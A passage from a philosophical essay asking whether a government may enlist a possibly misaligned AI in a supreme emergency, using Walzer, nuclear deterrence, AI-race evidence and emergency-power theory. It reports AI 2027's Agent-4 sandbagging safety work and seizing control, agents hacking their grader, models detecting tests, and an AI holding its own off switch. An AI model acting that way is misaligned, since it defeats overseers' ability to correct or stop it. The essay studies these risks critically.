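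Huemer argues that the doctrine of double effect does not avoid these problems, even though ministers who are unsure what will happen still know that they do not intend to kill the innocent. He imagines a bomber who destroys a city to frighten its government. The bomber says that he only needed the inhabitants to die and didn't care whether they were innocent. To condemn him, the rule has to forbid deliberately killing people whom one has good reason to believe innocent. The rule then needs a standard for how good that reason must be, which brings back the question about probability. The ministers who bombed the supposed barracks on the AI's word would face the same question.

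The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a way to build absolute rules into ordinary calculations of expected value while still allowing small risks. Suppose that saving lives can't be worth more than 100 points, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No benefit could then justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough one could justify a risk of up to 10%. In the working case, however, if saving 70 million lives is already worth almost 100 points, saving 8 billion can't be worth much more, so the end of humanity might count as hardly worse than the end of one nation.

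Huemer would give up absolute rules and count a 1% chance of breaking any moral rule, however serious, one hundredth as much as certainly breaking it. This is close to the threshold deontologist's calculation. Absolutists can still forbid plans that they know involve murder, but none of these repairs gives them a convincing limit on how much danger a government may impose on everyone.

### The precedent of nuclear deterrence

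States already accept some risk of a worldwide catastrophe to protect themselves. In its basic form, nuclear deterrence is a threat to answer a nuclear attack by destroying the enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. Rendall (2007) notes in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* that nuclear weapons are often described as a Faustian bargain that makes war less likely at the risk of appalling carnage.

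Walzer thinks the threat behind nuclear deterrence is immoral, even if nobody ever carries it out. He compares it to police trying to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. But he also thinks deterrence is easy to live with because it injures nobody. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer replies that, unlike the babies, the hostages of nuclear deterrence lead normal lives.

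Walzer says deterrence is meant to guard against both nuclear destruction and domination through nuclear blackmail. He thinks a state cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use the bomb unless it threatens to respond in kind. He concludes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". States threaten evil in order to avoid doing it, and the evil would be so terrible that threatening it seems defensible by comparison.

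This argument may be the most helpful one in Walzer's book for a government that wants to enlist a suspect AI. His defence of bombing German cities depended on the special evil of Nazism. His defence of deterrence requires only that surrender would mean losing values central to the nation's existence as an independent state, whether or not the Soviet Union was as evil as Nazi Germany. If it takes a less terrible threat to justify running a risk than to justify killing civilians, the loss of independence might be enough to justify using the AI in the working case.

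But a deterrent succeeds if it is never used, whereas the AI must act for the plan to succeed. Leaders who make a nuclear threat can still decide not to carry it out. Walzer quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who said he would not want to retaliate against an enemy's cities even after a nuclear attack had killed millions of Americans.

Walzer is much stricter about using nuclear weapons than about threatening to use them. Strategists in the late 1950s and early 1960s proposed limited nuclear wars, with attacks on military installations and major economic targets but not on entire cities. Walzer accepts that the two sides might conceivably keep to such limits, but he thinks the danger of escalation is great enough to rule out using the weapons first. Ministers who enlisted an AI under strict limits would face a similar objection, because they could not be sure that the limits would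 hold once it had the access it needed.

Walzer defends deterrence, but he also holds that states must take opportunities to escape from it, and must even run risks to do so. Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, finds two positions in Walzer's chapter. He agrees that states should take risks to change what is necessary, and rejects the view that they should settle for coping with a supposedly permanent emergency. States can act on this duty by negotiating and dismantling their weapons, but a state can't act on it once it has given an AI the power to prevent the AI's removal.

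*Deterrence and Deontology* rejects the argument that deterrence is immoral because it requires an intention to commit mass murder, but accepts that there are other strong moral arguments against it. An argument about intention would not apply to the government in the working case either, because the government does not want the AI to harm outsiders. The objection to enlisting the AI has to be the danger itself. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines the main reasons states have given for acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency, and finds most of them badly flawed. The fact that states have taken one such risk is therefore weak evidence that taking another is permissible.

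In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide definitively whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. Benbaji cites the opinion as support for treating supreme emergency as a form of self-defence. It offers a government only modest help, because the court left the question open rather than granting permission. The judges also wrote about the survival of a state, and a state can cease to exist without its people being massacred. But they did not say that a danger to other countries always outweighs one state's survival.

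### If the rival's victory would endanger everyone

The best reply is that refusing the AI may not keep outsiders safe. The rival may have a possibly misaligned AI of its own and may be less careful with it. In that case, the government should count only the risk that using its AI would add to what the world would face anyway.

In the numerical example, suppose that destroying the community would leave the rival free to use its own AI, with a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the state fights alone, the rival has a 50% chance of succeeding, so the risk to the world is 0.5%. Using the state's AI reduces the rival's chance of success to 10% and the risk from the rival's AI to 0.1%. This 0.4-point reduction means the state's own AI could pose a risk of up to 0.75%, instead of 0.35%, before the expected losses exceeded the gains. If the rival's success carried a 10% chance of killing everyone,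 the limit would rise to 4.35%.

With that last figure, almost the whole justification comes from protecting the world, and the 28 million expected lives saved in the community add little to it. The government would be claiming to make billions of outsiders safer rather than asking them to run a risk for its own sake. Britain could make a similar claim in 1940, when Nazism threatened far more than one country. If the government's claim were true, it would answer the objection that outsiders gain nothing from the plan.

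The working case does not provide the evidence this claim needs. An enemy may intend to destroy one state without endangering anyone else. If the rival would use its AI only because the state had used its own, the state could not count that danger as a reason to go first. Walzer makes the same point about Hiroshima when he distinguishes a threat that comes from the enemy from one that a government creates through its own policy. The state's AI also might not replace the danger from the rival's. If the rival responded by giving its AI more power, the world would face two suspect systems at once.

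Waldron considers whether supreme emergency might apply neutrally, so that enemies could also appeal to it. Two governments might each believe that the other's victory would endanger humanity, and each might use the argument to justify enlisting an AI to prevent it. Their estimates of the danger could also be biased. McMahan (1986) observed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to describe the effects of nuclear war and play down the Soviet threat, while supporters stressed the Soviet threat and said that people could survive a nuclear war. A government that wanted to enlist an AI would be tempted to exaggerate the danger from its rival and understate the danger from its own system.

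When both systems are suspect, everyone would be safer if neither side used one. Walzer similarly thinks that mutual nuclear disarmament is clearly better than deterrence, but that the two countries can achieve it only by working closely together, and that either country acting alone will probably choose deterrence. An enemy bent on massacre may refuse any such agreement. But a government that says it is acting for the whole world should at least propose one before it uses the AI, and should accept some extra risk of its own defeat to secure the agreement.

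## Whether a contest over AI could be a supreme emergency

Two countries not at war may still compete to build the stronger AI, and each may fear that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many Americans already describe relations with China in these terms. If losing such a race would be a supreme emergency, a government could claim a right to use a possibly misaligned AI before any fighting began. The people quoted here on AI do not invoke Walzer's doctrine, so the verdicts on their arguments are inferences from the doctrine's conditions.

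### What the loser would lose

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of the fear, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves open what the loser would lose. A country that came second might lose sales, prestige and some bargaining power, as countries often have without disaster. Walzer would not call this an emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he rejects wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger. He says a state may strike first only if its rival means to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. He wrote that test for ordinary wars, but a fear too weak to justify attacking an army can hardly justify setting aside the rules that protect everyone else.

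Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points to a more serious danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does not propose using possibly misaligned systems, and says his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But a government that wanted to use such a system could argue from the same premise.

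The best case for an emergency rests on what a much stronger AI might do. Once AI can do AI research, progress could speed up sharply. The leading country might then reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, while its rivals were still months behind. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that such a system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the enemy's nuclear deterrent and let the leading state dictate terms to everyone. If machines also replaced its soldiers and police, its subjects could not hope for a mutiny, and the dictatorship might never end.

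That would be horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard, and it would threaten civilised life everywhere, which was Rawls's concern. In one respect it would be worse than a Nazi victory, because the Nazis depended on people who might one day have refused to serve.

However, the argument holds only if the rival reaches superintelligence first, stays ahead long enough to use it, and wants to conquer or dominate other countries. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that other writers think spies would soon erase any lead.

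The rival must also keep control of its own AI. If developers cannot tell whether their systems are loyal, a dictator probably cannot either, and his victory might leave the AI in charge instead of him. A government can consistently fear both outcomes, but if it wants to use an AI that may be disloyal, it has to explain why it expects the rival's AI to obey the rival.

### How close the danger is

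Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that much stronger action against the risks of AI would require better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed then. He was discussing regulation, but it seems fair to apply the same standard to the claim that a rival is about to win.

Some of the best public evidence concerns computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the largest AI data centres in China for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, used the count to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and from that estimated that the chips inside were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about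 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Chip production follows a similar pattern. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) write that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One of the main obstacles is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

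However, Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap. Chinese developers have also done far more with their computers than one would expect from the hardware figures. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months. Stealing a model could close the gap faster, although the thief would still need computers to run it.

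China's aims are harder to establish than its chip supply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at most mental tasks. He described their goal as putting AI to use (Chan 2026). Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Governments can change their plans or hide them, so this evidence does not rule out the danger. Still, the United States was ahead at the end of 2026, and its rival had far fewer chips and no publicly known plan to conquer anyone with AI, which made its position very different from Britain's in the summer of 1940.

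People who see an emergency can reply that an AI race may have a point of no return long before anyone suffers harm. If AIs do the research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it, and a government that waited for visible preparations for conquest would act too late. International law leaves some room for this reply. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Nobody can show that a rival's victory in the AI race is certain or inevitable. The possibility of such a victory is a good reason to prepare early, but a weak reason to take a measure that only desperation could justify.

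The reply also gives the side that is behind the stronger claim to be in a supreme emergency. If a small lead can become permanent, China has more to fear from the United States than the United States has from China, so an American official who accepts the argument would have to let his Chinese counterpart use it first. If the leader may also invoke it, because it might lose its lead, then both sides are in a supreme emergency at once and the condition of imminence restrains neither.

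### What else a government could try

A country that leads by six to twelve months has time to look for alternatives, and one American company has already decided it could spare a few weeks. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. According to the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

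Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay achieves much less. In the group's model, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

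If each week of delay shortened the American lead over China by a week, a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead, and a three-day delay less than 2%. Anthropic's decision therefore shows that a leading developer can hold back without losing to a rival, but it is little evidence of whether a country could do so for long enough to make AI safe. Lifland estimates that a rule against using new models for AI research in their first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

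They disagree about whether to seek that agreement by stopping first. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

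There is some reason to think talks could succeed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A model cannot show that real governments would keep to a moratorium or that inspectors could catch violations. But the claim that a pause is infeasible is also a prediction. Before a government accepts a danger as grave as using a possibly misaligned AI, it ought to test that prediction by offering a pause, unless the offer itself would be ruinous. This is a stronger objection to the claim that using such an AI is already a last resort than to Amodei's position, since he does not make that claim.

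In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. The sabotage would start with covert interference or cyberattacks and could escalate to bombing data centres. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that could make the threat credible would have another way to counter a rival's bid for domination without handing power to an AI it did not trust.

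The threat works only if each side can judge how close the other is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. Limited attacks must also pass a moral test, which Renic (2026) discusses in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. A state should not launch a small strike that is likely to grow into open war, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres might well lead to one. A covert cyberattack would probably be less dangerous. If it failed, the government would still command its own forces, so it should normally try a cyberattack before handing those forces to a possibly misaligned AI.

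A government could also use a weaker AI that its evaluators have better reason to trust. To rule out this option, the government has to show that the weaker AI would not be good enough, not just that the suspect system is more capable.

### Whether the suspect AI would avert the danger

Even a government with no alternatives needs grounds for thinking that the AI's help would work. In discussing AI that advises governments on whether to use force, Renic examines the related rule that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success. He does not consider an AI with hidden goals, but he doubts that even an honest one could advise governments well.

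Governments have often overestimated their chances in war, and experts sometimes underestimate a country's chances. In February 2022, for example, both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Renic argues that even an AI without fear or resentment can only be as good as its data, that will and luck are hard to measure, and that the AI's errors may be harder to find than a human adviser's.

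If the AI is under suspicion, some of the errors could be deliberate. In the working case, the general staff's confidence rests on a plan that the AI devised. If the AI wants access to the state's networks more than it wants victory, it has reason to make the plan look better than it is. The staff should therefore discount any forecast that they cannot check without its help. They are turning to the AI because it can plan better than they can, so they may be unable to check much.

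Renic also insists that success be measured against a just peace, not merely the enemy's defeat. When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, nobody doubted that it would win, but the country then disintegrated and slave markets appeared on its coast. By Renic's standard, a government that defeats its rival but leaves the AI in charge has not succeeded.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival will impose a dictatorship. Enlisting the AI cuts this to 5% but creates a 20% chance that the AI will take control itself. The chance of being ruled by either the rival or the AI then falls from 40% to 25%, a much smaller gain than the fall from 40% to 5% that the general staff might cite. If the chance of an AI takeover were 35%, there would be no gain.

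No government in 2026 could use an evaluation to determine whether the figure was 20% or 35%, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Accidents are another kind of evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same failing could cause catastrophic damage.

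The incident shows that AI agents can pursue success by means nobody authorised, but not what they would do with a country's armed forces once they had won. Even the less sinister interpretation, that the agents cared only about completing their assignment, is troubling for a government in an emergency, because such an AI might defeat the rival by attacking neutral countries that stood in its way.

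### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines a decision of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running. It also handles the company's cybersecurity.

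An older system, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal states show it thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. Company leaders object that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

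After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, a joint committee of officials and company leaders considers whether to keep using Agent-4. In one of the scenario's two endings, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs eventually exterminate humanity. In the other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and humanity survives.

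The reader knows that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the committee does not, so it would be unfair to judge the vote by the outcome. The committee can reasonably argue from what it knows that the danger is imminent, because a two-month lead is short when AIs do years of research in weeks. The danger might also be terrible enough for a supreme emergency if losing the lead meant Chinese control of the future, as the majority fears.

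The argument from last resort is much weaker. In *AI 2027*, China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August, without success. By the time of the vote, European leaders are holding summits to demand a pause, and China has joined the demand. China might be bluffing, or might want a pause only because it is losing, but a government cannot say that its rival leaves it no choice while it ignores the rival's offer to stop.

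The committee also had ways to stay ahead without Agent-4. In August, before Agent-4 existed, American AIs were already making research 25 times as fast, and China's were making it 10 times as fast, so going back to Agent-3 would not have immediately put the United States behind. The White House also had a plan to seize other American companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. China's systems would have kept improving, and the scenario does not say whether these measures would have been enough, but nobody on the committee seems to have asked whether they would be.

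The majority's handling of the warning signs is worse than its impatience. Its members accept fixes that remove the symptoms, and they too readily believe that the fixes have worked. A government in a genuine emergency might have to use a suspect system despite the warnings, but it would still have to treat the warnings as real.

The scenario in *AI 2027* is not evidence of how a real AI or government would behave. The AI Futures Project chose the two-month gap and decided that the fixes would fail, and *AI 2027* includes a note that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. A different scenario could have been written in which Agent-4 was loyal and pausing was fatal. The story is useful because it shows how a close rival can dominate a decision even when the people making it have other options.

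The race is closer in a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where two other American companies are one month behind OpenBrain. A company with rivals that close would find it harder to stop alone. But such rivals don't create an emergency for the state, because it can order all the companies to stop together.

### Emergencies of a government's own making

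OpenBrain largely created its own dependence on Agent-4, and American officials created some of the danger from China by preferring a bigger lead to a treaty. Under international law, a state may not plead necessity for breaking an international obligation if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". This rule is in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Otherwise, the article allows the plea only if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the state owes the obligation, or of the international community.

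In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the same rule. Hungary had abandoned work on a joint dam project and pleaded danger to the environment. The court found no grave and imminent peril, and added that Hungary could not have relied on one anyway, because it had helped bring the situation about. The Commission's commentary says that a state's contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental, to rule out the plea. Otherwise almost no state could use it, since few international crises are caused entirely by one side.

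Enlisting an AI might not break any treaty, in which case Article 25 would not apply. As a moral test, however, the article fits an AI race well. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If China began racing because American leaders had announced that the winner would take everything, those leaders would have contributed substantially to the danger.

A government might also contribute to the danger by supplying its rival. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply an amount of computing power that China's own chipmakers could not match before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. The exports would also help Chinese developers close the gap with leading American models. A government that approved such sales for the income could hardly claim two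 years later that China's sudden progress had left it no choice. But refusing to sell could also increase the danger, by convincing China that it must race to escape American control. Since either choice could increase the danger, a government should count as contributing only if it helped to create the danger when it could have foreseen this and had a reasonable alternative.

Even then, Article 25 seems too strict as a rule of morality. A father who carelessly sets fire to his house may still break down a neighbour's door if that is the only way to get his children out. He is to blame for the fire and must pay for the door, but his children should not die for his carelessness. Likewise, citizens who face massacre keep their claim to protection even if their ministers ran a reckless race. Because the ministers are at fault, they have a heavier duty to compensate anyone their rescue harms,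 and everyone else has a reason to distrust their account of the emergency.

Walzer's test for Hiroshima is whether a government could remove the danger by changing its own aims. This test is easier to defend because it concerns what the government can still change. In an AI race, the leading side can often remove some of the danger by slowing down, accepting inspections or giving up the attempt to dominate. If its rival would still conquer it after that, the test no longer rules out a supreme emergency. But a government that has never tried these steps does not know whether its rival would do so.

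### The atomic scientists

In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began in response to a threat much closer to a supreme emergency. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilard and many other refugees from Nazism supported building an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first.

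In November 1944 an American intelligence mission searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had joined the bomb project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he resigned. Almost all his colleagues stayed. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that many stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan or worried about their careers. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two more on Japan in August.

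Those who stayed could argue that the war against Japan gave them a new reason to continue, but they could not defend that reason by appealing to the fear of Hitler. The emergency that had justified starting the project was over, though the laboratories, the money and the scientists' curiosity remained.

The estimates of China's computing power are less conclusive than the Strasbourg papers, because they measure a rival's means and not its progress, but they bear on the same question. If a government accepts a dangerous AI because it fears a rival's lead, evidence that the rival is well behind should weaken the case for using it. The government ought to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project in December 1944, and Rotblat could leave Los Alamos. But a government that had given an AI control of its defences and of the AI's own off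 switch might be unable to stop, even if it discovered that the rival had never been close.

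## Who may judge that an emergency is supreme

In 1944 the people who could have ended the Manhattan Project were also running it. Leaders who declare an emergency have a similar conflict of interest, because they usually gain power by doing so, and they also judge under fear. Walzer warns that talk of emergencies and crises often serves to "prepare our minds for acts of brutality". He asks leaders to take the best advice they can get, and he imagines what a detached observer would think, but he does not assign the decision to any institution.

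### Churchill's imaginary vote

Churchill defended the bombing of German cities by saying that if Londoners voted that night on an agreement with Germany to stop the bombing of all cities, the overwhelming majority would refuse. Nobody held such a vote, but in the 1941 poll on reprisal raids, the nearest thing to one, only 45% of central Londoners favoured the raids, a far smaller share than in rural areas that few bombs had reached. Walzer finds the result heartening and thinks British morale would have allowed a different sort of leadership.

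We can conclude little more than that from the poll, because it asked about reprisals, not about whether Britain would lose the war without the bombing, and 45% is a large minority. A campaign against the raids, run mostly by pacifists, attracted very little support. Churchill did not know what Londoners wanted, and the public was also poorly informed about the bombing. As late as 1944, surveys found that an overwhelming majority believed the raids were aimed only at military targets, even though there was by then plenty of evidence that they were not. Inside the government, a group of scientists sharply attacked Lord Cherwell's calculations about what the bombing could achieve, but the policy went ahead.

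The people who had lived through bombing were the least eager to inflict it on others. A government that claims to speak for people in danger should at least find out what they think and be wary of enthusiasm from those who are safe.

### Five theories of emergency power

The English philosopher John Locke left the decision to the executive. In his *Second Treatise of Government* he called this power prerogative, "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". Legislatures cannot foresee everything and often move too slowly, so a ruler may act where the law is silent, and sometimes against it. He acts legitimately if he does so for the public good, but a ruler who uses the power for his own advantage is a tyrant.

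Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, objects that Locke gives the ruler the benefit of the doubt. On Locke's theory, the people consent in advance to prerogative in general. If they think a ruler has abused it, no judge on earth can hear their complaint, so they can only put up with him or revolt. Revolution is such a drastic remedy that it leaves the ruler free in all but the worst cases. In the working case even that remedy might disappear, since people could hardly revolt against a government, or an AI, whose weapons no longer needed soldiers.

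The Roman Republic separated the person who declared the emergency from the person who ruled during it. The Senate advised that a dictator was needed, and one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named one. The dictator could serve for at most six months. According to legend, the dictator Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and went back to his farm after about two weeks.

Under this arrangement, the men who declared the emergency gave up power by doing so, which is a good reason to believe them. But it depended on the dictator's willingness to leave. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Enlisting an AI would resemble the Roman system in one way, because the ministers would declare the emergency and the AI would do the fighting. If the AI had hidden goals, however, it might not give up its power when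 the emergency ended.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no constitution could settle who decides whether an emergency exists. He began *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". He argued that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide whether the present danger is one and what to do about it. In his view, the real ruler is whoever can enforce that decision, even if the constitution assigns it to someone else.

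Schmitt's definition of the sovereign is hard to dismiss as a description of power, but it doesn't show that whoever can decide has a right to, or will decide well. Germany soon provided an example. Article 48 of its constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore public order. President Hindenburg used it at the request of Hitler's cabinet the day after the Reichstag burned in February 1933, and the decree remained in force until the Nazi regime fell. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party that spring. His definition is still useful here, if uncomfortable, because an AI that controlled the defences and the off switch could decide when the emergency ended, and would then count as the sovereign.

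In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a timetable for emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then authorise the emergency for two or three months. The government would need 60% of the votes to extend it for another two months, 70% for the next two, and 80% for every extension after that. Once the 80% rule applied, 25 members of a 120-member parliament could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

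Israel's history shows why Ackerman wanted the majority required for renewal to rise. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948. The Knesset must renew the declaration every year, but, as *Permanent Emergency* describes, renewal has become routine. Rising majorities would make routine renewal much harder, but they could also end emergency powers while the emergency was still real. Walzer thinks Britain's supreme emergency lasted two years, and under Ackerman's rules little more than a fifth of Parliament could have ended the government's emergency powers by early 1941. Ackerman could reply that he was writing about terrorist attacks, which seldom threaten a state's existence, but that would mean his timetable was not meant for supreme emergencies.

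The fifth answer, from Gross, is to keep the law free of emergency exceptions and accept that officials will sometimes break it. In his example, the police are holding a woman who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. If they torture her even though the law forbids it, they must admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to approve what they did or punish them. The public might show its approval through an act of the legislature that protects the police from prosecution. Even then, the torture victim could receive compensation. Because officials cannot be sure of approval, Gross expects them to hesitate before they break the law.

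Thomas Jefferson acted on something like this theory when he bought Louisiana from France in 1803. He believed that the Constitution gave him no power to do it, and wrote that Congress must ratify the purchase and throw itself on the country's mercy. But he wrote this in a private letter, and the theory requires a public confession. General Andrew Jackson's case fits the theory more closely. In New Orleans in 1815, he ignored a judge's order to produce a prisoner and jailed the judge. The court fined him $1,000, which he paid himself, and Congress refunded it with interest 29 years later.

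Gross's model is weak because it relies on the public to judge what officials did. He observes that governments usually enjoy substantial, sometimes overwhelming, support in a crisis. People who believe a crime has just saved their lives are unlikely to punish it, and foreigners harmed by it cannot vote. The model also relies on officials to be honest about what they did, when they have every reason to deny it. Still, it has an advantage over Locke's model, because the public has to judge a particular act rather than just trust the ruler in general.

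### An enemy's emergency

A government that decides for itself whether its emergency is supreme must expect its enemies to do the same. Waldron asks whether those enemies may also use Walzer's doctrine, and the case of Norway shows how awkward this question can be. At Nuremberg, the Allies charged German leaders with aggression for invading Norway, although Britain had mined Norwegian waters the day before. The military historian Basil Liddell Hart wondered how the British and French governments "had the face" to approve the charge. Walzer thinks that Britain should have admitted that laying the mines broke international law, and that Germany was entitled to some military response, though not to conquer Norway.

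The German defendants argued that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act. The tribunal rejected this, holding that international law can be enforced only if claims of self-defence are open to investigation and judgment. The principle is sound, but no court applied it to Britain's minefield.

The International Court of Justice took the same view in 1997, in the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It ruled that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. The ruling came eight years after Hungary stopped work in 1989, partly because the two countries did not agree to go to court until 1993. The court could still tell them to negotiate over the project because the river and both governments still existed.

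These rulings suggest a test for the ministers in the working case, although neither Waldron nor the judges propose it. The ministers should write down their procedure for declaring an emergency, then imagine the enemy's cabinet using it to enlist its own suspect AI. If they would not trust the result, they have no good reason to ask the rest of the world to trust the result of their own use of the procedure.

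It's also possible that nobody should have the power to decide. Parsons and Wilson (2020), in *Walzer and War*, summarise the political philosopher Henry Shue's argument for rules of war without exceptions. Shue accepts that a more complicated rule might be better in theory, but the people who apply it will be frightened and short of information, and he thinks they are more likely to follow a simple prohibition correctly. If Waldron is right that Walzer was only thinking aloud, Walzer never meant a cabinet to use his doctrine to decide when it may set a rule aside.

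Shue is writing about combatants, and ministers usually have more time and better advice than a soldier under fire. His argument is therefore weaker when applied to a cabinet deciding whether to bomb a city for another month. It is weakened less when the cabinet can make a decision only once, because it cannot correct a mistake later.

### Who has legal power over AI now

In the United States, the powers a government would need to enlist an AI are divided. The president commands the armed forces, Congress controls federal spending, and private companies own the most capable models.

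Recent federal policy has mostly concerned the release of new models. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before they release it (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

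Within two weeks the government had shown that it didn't need that authority. It imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). In The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, a senior defence official promises to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't work with the government.

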